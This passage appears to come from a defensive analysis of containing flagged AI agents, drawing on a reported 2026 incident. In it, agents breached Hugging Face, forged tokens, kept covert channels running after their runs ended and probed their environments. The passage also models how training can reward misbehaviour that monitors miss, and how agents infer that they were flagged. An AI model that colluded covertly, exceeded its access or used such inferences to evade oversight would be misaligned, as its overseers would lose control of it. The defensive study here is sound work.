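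Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not remove what it learned either. When a container reset, the agent in it lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board, and some agents seem to have posted backups of their notes there for that reason. If a defender rolled an agent back to a point before a revocation, the agent might soon read about the revocation in its own earlier posts.

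A stopped agent can inform others without writing anything more. One agent set up a program that posted regular updates to the board, so that the last update showed when its container had reset. The updates would also have ended if the agent had been stopped for security reasons. Other agents left programs running that kept sending information to the board after the agents' own runs had finished. To stop an agent from communicating, the team therefore has to end its run and stop any programs it left running.

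Notes can also spread mistakes. One of the agents that wrongly predicted when containers would reset persuaded others to speed up their plans. A mistaken warning that a security team was investigating could also make agents hurry, even if no monitor had flagged any of them.

Still, agents may never read a given note. The board received more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and by the second day its main listing had grown to 14 megabytes. Clearing the board would remove most notes, but Wijk and colleagues also found agents exchanging files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which should uncover some of these channels earlier.

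### What a stopped run teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour behind high rewards more likely. If containment changes the reward, it can change the model, even if the agent didn't notice the containment.

The effect on training mainly concerns the companies that train models. A business that revokes a rented agent's token normally has no say in the model's training, though the developer might later train on a record of the run. But developers now also flag models during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes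 later, while the training run was still under way. A team that stops an attempt mid-run has to decide how the training process should treat it.

Suppose a forbidden behaviour earns a reward of R if the agent completes it, and a monitor stops it with probability d, in which case it earns nothing. Its expected reward is:

(1 − d)R

Suppose R is 1 and the permitted way of doing the task earns 0.6 on average. If the monitor stops the forbidden behaviour half the time, that behaviour earns 0.5 on average, so training favours the permitted one. If the monitor stops it only 30% of the time, the forbidden behaviour earns 0.7 and training favours it instead. The two earn the same when d, the share of attempts the monitor stops, is 40%.

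On an impossible task, permitted behaviour gets no reward, so forbidden behaviour gets more unless the monitor stops it every time. OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks, but says that faults and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task has a permitted solution. Misconduct can concentrate heavily on such tasks. In the July evaluation, the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board.

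A forbidden behaviour can also take several forms, and a monitor may catch some more often than others. The table uses invented numbers to compare a form the monitor flags in 50% of runs with one it flags in 10%, under four ways of treating flagged runs. The permitted behaviour still earns 0.6.

| Treatment of flagged runs | Average reward if flagged in 50% of runs | Average reward if flagged in 10% of runs | What training favours |
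|---|---|---|---|
| Stop them with no reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | The rarely flagged form |
| Penalise them by 1 | 0 | 0.8 | The rarely flagged form, by a wider margin over the other |
| Discard them from training | 1 in the half that remain | 1 in the 90% that remain | Both forms over the permitted behaviour |
| Leave the reward unchanged | 1 | 1 | Both forms equally |

Penalising flagged runs deters more than withholding the reward. With a penalty of 1, the permitted behaviour gets more reward on average once the monitor catches more than 20% of forbidden runs, instead of 40%. But the penalty also doubles the difference in average reward between the two forms, from 0.4 to 0.8, so training pushes harder towards the one the monitor misses. This happens even if the model doesn't know that a monitor exists.

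The model learns nothing from flagged runs that are discarded, but the remaining forbidden runs all earned the full reward, so training still strengthens the behaviour, only more slowly. More runs of the rarely flagged form remain, so training strengthens that form faster. If the monitor caught every forbidden run, discarding them would leave the model's tendency towards the behaviour roughly unchanged.

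Leaving the reward unchanged means scoring a run as if no monitor existed. Rarely flagged forms of the forbidden behaviour then lose their advantage, but the model still gets full reward for the behaviour. This makes most sense as a temporary measure while the developer repairs the task so that the behaviour no longer increases the reward.

False flags make this worse by lowering the reward for permitted behaviour. If the monitor also stops 20% of permitted runs and those runs get no reward, the permitted behaviour earns only 0.48, and even the form that the monitor flags half the time earns more.

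This calculation simplifies real training. A run may contain hours of good work before the flagged step, and a low reward can discourage that work too. Training also can't strengthen behaviour that the model never tries. The calculation gives the direction of the pressure, but not how quickly a model would respond to it.

### What the research model carried over

According to OpenAI, the agents that built a new message board two days after the server rebuild had been trained while the earlier board and unintended internet access existed. Rebuilding a server does not change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so any behavior that training had strengthened remained.

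OpenAI later reviewed its models' reasoning from training and found that some models had occasionally improvised ways to communicate, and that training had reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The same model also became more likely to probe its surroundings for weaknesses, particularly when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent gained full control of its environment, changed the time and received a positive reward. This reinforced working around missing capabilities, which is a bad lesson for an agent that may later lose a token.

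The transcripts complicate OpenAI's account somewhat, because the agents don't appear to have remembered an earlier board. The founder of the main board created test entries on the server for seven hours before it used one to ask for help, and it treated being able to send messages as a discovery. Other agents expressed great surprise at finding the board. But training can make an idea more likely to occur to a model without leaving a memory of its source, and OpenAI claims only that the reinforcement "likely" made the idea more evident.

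Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this explanation. Apollo Research may provide some independent evidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed an agreement in November 2026 for Apollo to assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo is to see flagged behaviours and records of interventions in training, and plans to publish two reports.

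OpenAI had to contain the model itself because a new server could not contain what the model had learned. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and moved the stored copies to restricted storage. A contained model can still pass on habits if another model has already trained on its output. OpenAI now plans to test models whose output is used to train others, even if it never releases them.

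### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, but should not let automated graders see a model's chain of thought.

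The chain of thought is useful to a monitor because it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of an intent to misbehave, which training may punish when it appears in the output. If a grader also punished that intent when it appeared in the reasoning, training could favour runs that left it out but misbehaved in the same way. In the formula, that would lower d without making the misbehaviour less rewarding.

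Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't completely solve this. If a monitor flags a run because of its reasoning and the team then gives that run a low reward, the reward still depends on what the model wrote. A developer can reduce the problem by penalizing only actions and using flags from the reasoning to investigate. But the developer will sometimes have to stop a run because of its reasoning, and even discarding that run gives some advantage to runs whose reasoning raised no flag.

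The size of this effect in practice is unclear. Graders accidentally saw the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. That is reassuring about those runs, but stronger or longer exposure could have a different result.

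### Published incident reports

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which may come to include reports about contained agents. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of alerts, the accounts that responders deleted and the early signs they missed. A later model trained on this report could be better at recognizing containment, and might assign a higher prior probability to having been flagged when its token fails.

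An agent can also read such a document during a run. The ExploitGym agents read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, which OpenAI had not implemented. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and wanting to understand the scorer was a main motive for attacking Hugging Face. A public description of oversight therefore affected what agents did, even though it was wrong about their system.

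This evidence concerns a paper that agents read while working, not incident reports in training data. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues measured whether published reports of containment change how later models behave. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model with the reports and another without them, then compare how the two react to a revoked token.

The benefits of disclosure are easier to identify. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July allowed OpenAI, a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's reports to the maker of the package server led to patches that protect other customers. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Companies already have reasons to avoid such logging and review, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern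 about discouraging future cooperation influenced some of their drafting and editing judgments.

A speculative effect on later models seems a weak reason to keep incidents secret, but it may be a reason to leave out some operational details. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to remove information about how often containers reset and how agents studied the resets, to protect its intellectual property. They removed it and did not think readers needed it to understand the incident. A security team could likewise leave out its exact alert thresholds and still publish what the agents did and how the team responded.

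## When to contain: at once, later, all together or in stages

The timing of containment can influence what an agent does when it learns it was flagged. If the security team revokes the invoicing agent's token within a minute, the agent has had little time to collect other credentials. If the team waits until it has found every credential the agent holds, the agent may have nothing left to use when it learns of the flag, but it keeps its access until then. Incident responders have argued about this choice since at least 2010, almost always with human intruders in mind.

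### The rule for human intruders

Microsoft's own security analysts decide when to contain an intruder mainly by how far the intruder has got. In most incidents they catch the intruder early and clean up each malicious email, infected machine or stolen account as they find it (Microsoft, 2020). If the intruder has set up several ways back in, they first list everything the intruder controls and then remove it all at once, which Microsoft calls the "Big Bang". They wait because a partial cleanup often tips off the intruder, who may then react in the ways the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns about.

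According to Microsoft, analysts can often delete phishing emails without alerting the sender, but an intruder will probably notice when analysts remove malware from a machine or take back an account. Revoking an agent's token is closer to taking back an account.

*M-Trends* (2010), a report by the security company Mandiant, illustrates the same trade-off with a chart of the defender's knowledge over time, which has a "strike zone" between acting too early and acting too late. A team that acts too early removes compromised machines one by one before it knows how far the intrusion extends. This hardly hinders the intruder and gives the company a false sense of safety. If the team acts too late, the intruder has spread so widely that cleaning up is slow and expensive. On average, the intruders Mandiant investigated had used stolen credentials to enter about 40 systems, so cleaning the first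 one a team found would usually have left most of their access in place.

Mandiant says a team is in the "strike zone" once it has identified all the compromised machines it knows of and can detect new compromises during and after cleanup. The definition is slightly circular, since any team has identified the machines it knows of. The ability to detect new compromises matters more in practice, because it gives the team a second chance if its list was incomplete.

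*Remediating Targeted-threat Intrusions* (Aldridge, 2012), a Black Hat security conference paper by Aldridge, who worked for Mandiant, describes what an intruder learns from a partial response. In its example, a team blocks the intruder's known servers, resets the known stolen passwords and rebuilds the known infected machines. The intruder can then tell which tools and servers the team has discovered. The intruder returns through a machine the team missed and avoids everything the team discovered, often until an outside party such as the police tells the company that it still has an intruder.

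The same would apply to an agent. If the company revokes the invoicing agent's token but leaves its separate login to the shared folders active, the agent has evidence that it was flagged and that the team overlooked the login.

Governments gave similar advice about Chinese state-sponsored intruders in telephone and internet networks. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from 12 other countries, describes how these intruders keep several ways into one router. They add their own addresses to the list of permitted ones, open extra ports, install login keys and build hidden tunnels, and some of these techniques make their activity look local in the logs. A defender who closed one port would leave the other ways in open. The agencies advise organisations hunting for them to understand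 all of the intruders' access before taking any visible action, to have the best chance of removing them completely.

This advice is based on experience, not published counts. Mandiant says it has responded to hundreds of intrusions and that rushed cleanups almost always fail, but it doesn't compare how often early and late cleanups failed. Aldridge's paper draws on Mandiant's cases, so it isn't independent support.

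### Where the rule stops applying

Aldridge allows exceptions to the rule. If criminals are in the middle of stealing cash from a bank, he says the bank should contain the attack immediately rather than spend weeks investigating, because continued access does more damage than a tip-off would. He also accepts early containment of particular systems when an intruder is about to steal something whose loss would severely harm the company. In each case he asks the team to weigh the harm of leaving the access open against the risk that a warned intruder stays longer.

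Aldridge wrote for companies that were new to targeted intrusions and could see little of their own networks. A company with experienced staff working around the clock may be able to find and stop an intruder within hours, before there is much to map. Once a company has completed a full cleanup, he recommends containing any new intrusion at the first sign of it, because the company is starting from a state it understands.

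*The Forgotten Factor* (2023), by the security company WithSecure, goes further and argues that much of the older advice is out of date. It reviews the dangers that responders traditionally associated with a badly timed cleanup. One was that a warned intruder would go quiet and wait, which WithSecure's responders had seen in less than 1% of their cases, all involving politically motivated intruders. Another was that an intruder would change all its methods at once, which they had seen in fewer than a handful of cases. Most intruders now want money, follow a standard playbook and can't easily switch to another.

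Ransomware has also made delay more dangerous. When most intruders wanted to stay unnoticed, a few more days of investigation might do little harm. But an intruder who plans to encrypt a company's files can shut the company down over a weekend.

WithSecure's figure for dormant intruders calls for some caution, because responders who lose track of a quiet intruder may record the case as solved, and because the company sells the monitoring it recommends as the remedy. Its experience also confirms the most relevant part of the older rule, since it has seen intruders move to another machine in under 30 minutes using access that responders had missed.

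For a serious incident, WithSecure recommends either "best-effort" containment, in which the team cuts off what it can within about 12 hours and expects to have missed something, or a timed cleanup within 72 hours of detection. The choice depends mainly on how close the intruder is to causing serious harm and how well the team can watch the network. A team with live monitoring should aim to be no more than 5 to 15 minutes behind the intruder, while one that has to collect and analyse evidence from each machine will be at least four hours behind.

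### A choice in numbers

WithSecure gave up on building a calculator for deciding when responders should act because neither it nor the rest of the industry had recorded the necessary data. This example therefore uses invented numbers to illustrate which facts matter.

Suppose the team can contain the invoicing agent now, with a 30% chance of missing a foothold. A missed foothold would do 100 units of harm on the company's scale, because the agent would have been warned and would still have a way in. The expected harm from acting now is 30% of 100, or 30 units.

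If the team investigates for 24 hours first, the chance of missing a foothold falls to 5%. During those hours the agent keeps its access and does harm at a rate of r per hour. The expected loss is then:

24r + 5

Waiting is better if 24r + 5 is less than 30, so r must be below about 1.04. An agent is therefore close to the limit if it does about 1% as much harm each hour as a missed foothold would do in total. The harm need not be steady, since a 1% chance each hour that the agent does harm of 100 also gives an r of 1.

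More generally, the limit on r is the reduction in the chance of missing a foothold, times the cost of a missed foothold, divided by the hours of waiting. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Waiting wins if r is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.04 |
| A missed foothold costs 1,000 | 10.4 |
| Good monitoring reduces the cost of a missed foothold to 20 | 0.21 |
| The investigation takes 72 hours | 0.35 |
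| The investigation takes four weeks | 0.04 |
| Acting now leaves only a 6% chance of a missed foothold | 0.04 |

The row with good monitoring illustrates WithSecure's argument with numbers. The team gains little by delaying containment to find every foothold if it will quickly catch an agent that returns through a missed one.

The four-week row is closer to Aldridge's situation, since his clients typically needed four to eight weeks to prepare. Waiting that long makes sense only if the intruder does very little more harm in the meantime. That may have been true for many of Mandiant's clients. According to Dark Reading's *An Advanced Persistent Threat Reality Check* (2011), intruders had first broken into most of 120 victim organisations two years before Mandiant arrived. An intruder who has already read a company's email for two years may not do much more damage in another month.

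The team doesn't have to choose between acting now and waiting a full day. Investigators often find the obvious footholds first, so suppose the chance of missing one falls by the same proportion every hour, from 30% at the start to 5% after 24 hours. The expected losses are then:

| Hours waited | Chance of a missed foothold | Expected loss if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
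| 0 | 30% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 19% | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| 12 | 12% | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| 24 | 5% | 17 | 29 | 53 |

When r is 1, waiting 12 hours is clearly better than acting immediately, but waiting 24 hours is hardly better. When r is 2, every delay in the table is worse than acting immediately. A team that has decided to wait should therefore keep checking whether waiting a few more hours would do more good than harm. WithSecure recommends reviewing the decision at least every four hours.

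Waiting to contain an agent helps only if investigators find its footholds faster than it creates them. If the agent makes new credentials as quickly as investigators list the old ones, waiting doesn't reduce the chance of missing something and only adds harm.

False flags strengthen the case for waiting when containment disrupts a lot of work. Suppose only 20% of flags are right, containing an innocent agent does 5 units of harm through lost work, and a 24-hour investigation would clear every innocent agent. Waiting then avoids an average of 4 units of harm per flag. It is the better choice if r, the hourly harm from an agent that really is misbehaving, is below about 1.9, compared with 1.04 without this saving. A team can avoid much of the lost work by choosing a form of containment that is easy to undo.

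Waiting also requires that no person or tool act early. Dark Reading reports an example from Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia, in which about 100 people had gathered to clean a network all at once when an antivirus update alerted the attackers and ruined the plan. A company that decides to watch the invoicing agent for six hours needs to check that no automatic rule will revoke its token in the second hour. Otherwise, the company takes on some of the risk of waiting and still alerts the agent.

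### Why agents leave less time

The July 2026 incident suggests that r can be high and can rise quickly. According to OpenAI, its agents went from running code in a single worker on Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A team that noticed them at the start and investigated for 24 hours would have finished about 11 hours after they gained that access, and one that took the four weeks in Aldridge's plan would have finished long after the intrusion ended.

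The agents also kept creating new ways in during those hours. They took over more machines, collected production credentials and shared some with agents in other runs. A list of footholds that was complete at noon could have been badly out of date by evening, so the chance of missing one might well have risen while the investigators worked.

However, whoever runs an agent can often stop it outright, which nobody can do to a human intruder. After a company revokes an intruder's password, the intruder can still think about what the failed login means. If the company ends every run of the invoicing agent, no model is left to draw a conclusion or try another token. This removes most of the reason to wait, because the older rule exists to prevent such a reaction.

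In the calculation, stopping every run lowers the chance that a missed foothold will matter. If that chance is 6% when the team stops every run immediately, and a day of investigation would reduce it only to 5%, waiting is better only if the agent does almost no harm during that day. The remaining risk comes from copies the team doesn't know about, programs that continue after a run ends, and credentials the agent has passed to someone else.

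Stopping an agent also does less damage to the investigation than locking out a human intruder. Investigators watch human intruders partly because they have no other way to learn what the intruders want. An agent normally leaves a transcript of its commands, their results and perhaps its reasoning, which the team can study after the run ends. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed most of what is known about the agents' motives from transcripts. A transcript can't show what the agent would have done next, but finding out is rarely worth the risk of letting a suspected break-in continue.

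Only the party that controls the runs can stop them. Hugging Face did not, so it was in much the same position as a company with a human intruder, but with less time. Stopping an agent may also warn a person. If somebody planted the instruction that led the invoicing agent to the salary file, that person may notice when the results stop arriving. The team then has to time its containment with that person in mind, even though the stopped agent can no longer react.

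A sudden stop can also disrupt the business. Microsoft's analysts act on their own against an ordinary user's account, but for a service account, which software uses to do its work, they first consult the account's owner because of the risk to the business. An agent that pays suppliers or answers customers may run under such an account. A company can reduce this delay by agreeing in advance who may stop the agent and what will take over its work. Fried and Toledo (2026), consultants at Mandiant, warn that a response slows down if people have to guess who has the authority to isolate a server while an attacker moves through the network.

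### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI set a time limit for deciding whether to pause flagged activity. It has expanded its use of automated monitors that examine a model's reasoning and actions, including during training and testing. The most severe alerts, such as those about a violation of a critical security boundary, page its staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

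The rule makes pausing the default. If it had applied to the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff who let the run continue would have had to show that the flag was wrong, and what they had found suggested that it was right.

OpenAI's plan also has a separate goal for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If the notification took that long and the teams then used all of their own 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for about an hour. That is much less than 13 hours, but long enough for it to copy a set of credentials to an outside service.

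The pause still depends on people. OpenAI says it expects the teams to pause, and those who are paged can end an experiment themselves. When it published the plan in August 2026, the company was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page. It was also developing tools to halt all runs of a given type of agent or task together, which would help if the suspect agent has hundreds of copies.

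OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after learning what the agents had done. An early page would have helped only if somebody acted on it, which the 30-minute rule is meant to ensure.

A rule like this will sometimes pause harmless runs, but it can be worthwhile even if many flags are wrong. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm in lost time and a real incident does 20 units per hour. Pausing is then better than letting the run continue for another hour if the flag has more than a 5% chance of being right. If pausing an agent would stop a hospital's bookings, the pause would do much more harm, so the flag would need a much higher chance of being right.

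### Cutting everything together

Some suspects have several footholds that nobody can remove by stopping a run. The defender then tries to remove all of them in one operation, so that losing one doesn't warn the suspect while it can still use another. For the invoicing agent, the steps would be:

1. Preserve the evidence. The team copies the agent's transcripts, its notes and the server logs before changing anything, because the changes may destroy them. Microsoft's analysts keep a copy of every phishing email they delete for the same reason.
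2. Plan the operation where the suspect can't read about it. In July, the agents gained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so a plan discussed there might have been open to them. If the invoicing agent can read the company's shared folders and calendars, the plan should not appear in either.
3. List every credential and every copy of the agent. The list should include refresh tokens, open sessions, scheduled jobs and programs that the agent left running. It should also cover access that nobody meant to give. The agents in July obtained tokens valid for a year from OpenAI's package server, and they connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network.
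4. Prepare replacements for everyone else who uses the affected credentials. Aldridge found the company-wide password change the hardest part of most cleanups, because a team has to find out which applications depend on each service account. The team should also store the new credentials out of the suspect's reach, which the defender in one of the cyber exercises failed to do.
5. Cut everything together. WithSecure recommends settling beforehand who will carry out each action, how and how long it will take. When Microsoft's analysts take back a user's account, they disable it, reset its password and separately expire all its tokens, since an open session might otherwise survive.
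6. Verify the result. The team tries each old credential from a clean machine, confirms that it fails, and watches for anyone who tries to use it later.

Containment steps taken "together" are rarely simultaneous. Aldridge's cleanups took 24 to 48 hours, typically over a weekend, which would give an intruder time to notice the first password reset and react. He therefore disconnects the company from the internet first, so that an outside intruder can't see the later steps or interfere with them. The team then resets passwords, rebuilds machines and checks its work before reconnecting.

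Cutting the internet connection may not stop an agent that runs on the company's own machines. Pausing every run can serve the same purpose and takes much less time. If the team pauses the invoicing agent before revoking its token, the agent can't use the token during the few minutes when some services still accept it. The team should resume the runs only after verifying that access is cut off, for the same reason that Aldridge reconnects last.

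Even careful preparation may miss something, as OpenAI missed the version of its research model that it found only on 29 July. A team should therefore monitor closely after the operation. If the suspect reappears, the team should follow Aldridge's advice for the period after a cleanup, which is to contain it immediately, before it can build up several footholds again.

### When the suspect can make new credentials

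A complete list of credentials is not enough if the suspect can make more. As the July agents showed at OpenAI, someone who steals a server's signing key can create new tokens for as long as the key stays valid. These tokens can be for any user and carry any permissions, and a service that checks only the signature will accept them.

The server's records don't help much, since the server never issued the forged tokens. The team might find some by looking for tokens that the server has no record of issuing, but only after someone has used them.

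Hugging Face had the same problem. Agents used signing material stolen from it to forge a token and download a private 731-megabyte file. OpenAI notes that agents able to create administrator tokens didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server. A search for suspicious programs or accounts could have found nothing even though the agents could still get back in.

To contain such a suspect, the defender has to replace the signing key and make every service reject the old one. Every legitimate token signed with the old key then fails at once, so the replacements need to be ready. In a routine key change, a company may accept both keys for a while so that nobody loses access, but during containment that overlap would leave the suspect's forged tokens working.

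If the agent still controls the server that holds the new key, it can steal that key as it stole the old one. The team therefore has to remove the agent from the server before changing the key, and may have to rebuild the server first. Aldridge's order of isolating before resetting passwords helps here too.

Replacing a signing key gives each agent that loses access an unusually weak signal that it was flagged. Every user's token fails at the same time, which looks much more like an outage or planned maintenance than a response to one agent. This is a rare case where the more thorough measure is also the less revealing one, but it interrupts service for everyone else.

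### Containing in stages

A company may have good reasons to contain in stages. Aldridge accepts several smaller cleanups instead of one large one if the network is big or the intrusion extensive. If a company has 40 agents in different departments, revoking all their credentials in one afternoon could stop its deliveries and payroll. By starting with two departments, the team can find out which replacements don't work before they affect every department.

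Containing in stages also helps a team that has to act before it understands the incident. WithSecure describes best-effort containment as a series of waves, each with its own aim. The first might stop data from leaving the network, and a later one might try to remove the intruder. If the team discovers after the first wave that the flag was wrong, it has interrupted less work than if it had contained everything at once.

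The disadvantage of staged containment is that each stage can warn whatever the team has not yet contained. Suppose the team contains ten copies of an agent two at a time, and each of the first four stages has a 20% chance of warning the copies still running. The chance that at least one stage warns them is about 59%. If the stages are two hours apart, the last two copies also keep their access eight hours longer than the first two.

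Human intruders have reacted as assumed in this calculation. Mandiant reports that when they detect a cleanup, they try to set up additional footholds and improve their malware. Nobody has published comparable evidence for agents. The notice about a Hugging Face token that no longer worked shows that agents can report a lost credential to others, but not that its readers suspected defenders were responding or prepared for that.

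Spreading out one agent's losses may make the cause harder to identify, because they no longer come soon after the action that prompted them. (A defender can add random delays for this purpose.)

But a series of losses can also make the cause easier to identify. Suppose the agent again starts with a 1% probability of having been flagged, then loses access to three services. If all three fail at once, the failures probably share a cause and count as one piece of evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of a flag rises to about 9%. If the services fail on three different days for seemingly unrelated reasons, the agent may count three pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 10. The probability then rises to about 91%, so staging disguises the first loss better than the third.

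The order of the stages can reduce the risk from warning agents that haven't been contained yet. If the agents communicate through a shared server, the team can close that channel in the first stage so that agents contained early can't notify the others through it. Agents can see that the channel has closed, but the change looks the same to all of them, including those the team doesn't suspect. The first stage should also remove the access that could do the most harm, because a warned agent that can still issue its own credentials is a much greater concern than one that can only read harmless information.

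## Hiding the response among routine changes

A containment action reveals less if the same change often happens to agents that nobody flagged. In the original invoicing example, a failed token raised the probability of a flag from 1% to 29%, mainly because ordinary failures occurred in only 2% of hours. Suppose they occur in 50% of hours instead. A flagged agent's token then keeps working through the hour only if the team doesn't revoke it (20%) and nothing else breaks it (50%), so it fails with probability 90%. The likelihood ratio falls to 90/50, or 1.8, and a failed token raises the probability of a flag from 1% to only about 1.8%.

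A company could replace its tokens so often that a rejected one is very little evidence that an agent was flagged. Each agent would need a quick way to get a new token, since no company would want tokens that break half the time and stay broken.

### The refused renewal

When routine rotation ends an unflagged agent's token, the agent asks for a new one and receives it. A team that wants to keep a flagged agent out has to refuse the request, and that refusal is evidence of a flag even when frequent rotation disguises the failed token. If ordinary faults still prevent renewal in only 2% of hours, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 40, and the probability of a flag goes back up to 29%.

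Rotation therefore gives the defender time only until the next renewal. Revoking the token immediately cuts off the agent's access, but the agent may ask for a new token within seconds. If the defender instead leaves the token alone and refuses the next one, the agent sees nothing unusual until the refusal, but it can keep using the old token.

The company could also try to disguise refusals by refusing unflagged agents at random. In 10,000 hours of the example, the team revokes about 80 tokens. Raising the rate of lasting failures from 2% to 50% would interrupt unflagged agents in another 4,752 hours, or about 59 interruptions for each revocation it helped to hide. Few companies would accept that many interruptions to keep an agent unsure whether it was flagged.

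### Scheduled rotation and short-lived credentials

A company that already issues one-hour tokens can contain an agent by letting its current token expire and refusing to issue another. If the agent is flagged at a random moment, its token has 30 minutes left on average. With five-minute tokens the average is two and a half minutes, so waiting for the token to expire delays containment only slightly.

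Waiting for a token to expire on schedule also avoids an early revocation that could reveal the flag. A service often tells a program how long its token will last, so if the team revokes a one-hour token after 35 minutes, the agent can tell that it didn't expire, even if many other tokens expire that day.

Short token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the server that issues the tokens. If that server is down for five minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens will need a new token during the outage, compared with about one in twelve agents with one-hour tokens.

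Credential rotation can also go wrong. In March 2025, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare were replacing a credential for its R2 storage service. They put the new credential in a development copy of the service instead of the live one, then deleted the old credential (Cloudflare, 2025). For 1 hour and 7 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed. Other Cloudflare services that depend on R2 also had errors.

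An agent using R2 that afternoon would have lost access for a reason unrelated to its conduct. Such accidents help disguise containment, but a company can't plan them. A company that rotates credentials more often also has more chances to make this mistake, unless it automates the work well.

### A game of taking back control

Besides disguising a response, routine rotation is meant to take a credential back from someone who may have stolen it unnoticed. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) modeled this problem in *FlipIt* as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a machine.

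Either player can move at any time, at a cost, and the latest player to move controls the resource. Neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who was in control only by moving, and if the player already had control, the move was wasted. Each player's score, which van Dijk and colleagues call the benefit, is:

benefit = share of time in control − (cost of a move × moves per unit of time)

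Suppose an intruder steals the invoicing agent's token every 10 days, the company replaces it every day, and each schedule starts at a random point. The intruder steals the token in one of every ten intervals between replacements and holds it for half a day on average, so it has control 5% of the time. If each replacement is as bad for the company as losing control for 0.05 days (72 minutes), the company's benefit is its 95% of time in control minus 5% for the daily replacements, or 90%.

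Replacing the token every five days would cost less but leave the intruder in control 25% of the time, for a benefit of 74%. Replacing it every six hours would cut the intruder's share to about 1%, but the higher cost would limit the benefit to 79%. With these numbers, daily replacement is the best regular schedule.

The company can make stealing the token pointless by replacing it often enough. Suppose a theft is worthwhile to the intruder only if it gives, on average, more than two days of control. If the company replaces the token more than once every two days, even an intruder who knows exactly when each replacement happens does best to give up. An intruder with no information about the timing should give up once the company replaces it more than once every four days.

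### Regular or random timing

Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an opponent who learns nothing during the game, moving at regular intervals from a random starting point beats moving at random intervals with the same average rate. If the company replaces a token exactly every 24 hours, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average. If the intervals instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 24 hours, the thief can use it for 24 hours on average, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one.

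The result changes if the attacker learns when the defender last moved. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that an attacker who has stolen a password can detect a reset by trying to log in. If resets follow a regular schedule, this attacker can strike immediately after each one and stay in control almost all the time, unless resets are so frequent that attacking isn't worthwhile. If the intervals between resets are exponentially distributed, the chance of a reset in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing when it happened gives the attacker no advantage.

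The researchers also simulated a defender who waits for a fixed period after each move before the random interval begins, to avoid paying for a second reset immediately after the first. When the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, the defender's benefit rose from 0.50 with purely exponential intervals to 0.72. When the costs were equal, it rose from 0.13 to 0.16. These results come from a model and don't measure any real company's security.

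Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply the game to password policy and recommend resetting passwords at random intervals instead of the common fixed 90 days. They warn that too much variation can do the defender more harm than good. They also advise defenders to limit what an attacker can learn about when they act, for example by not recording when they cleaned a system. A company that needs such records for an investigation could instead store them where its agents can't read them.

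Random timing isn't always better when the defender's moves are visible. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a defender who moves openly against a hidden attacker. If the attacker draws the timing of its attacks independently from a fixed distribution, defending at regular intervals is the best schedule the defender can fix in advance. The case for randomness depends on whether the attacker would exploit a regular schedule.

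In practice the defender may not know this. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticises FlipIt for relying on detailed prior knowledge of the attacker, and proposes that defenders use partial feedback to learn when to reset keys. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to choose a player's moves. The original FlipIt paper left many questions open about this kind of adaptive play.

### What the game implies for a flagged agent

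An agent learns nothing about flags from a replacement schedule that the company sets in advance, because the schedule is the same whether or not a monitor has flagged anyone. The agent can learn something only when the team departs from the schedule. If the company replaces tokens every midnight, a token that fails at 10:20 in the morning has failed for some other reason, and the probability of a flag is still 29%.

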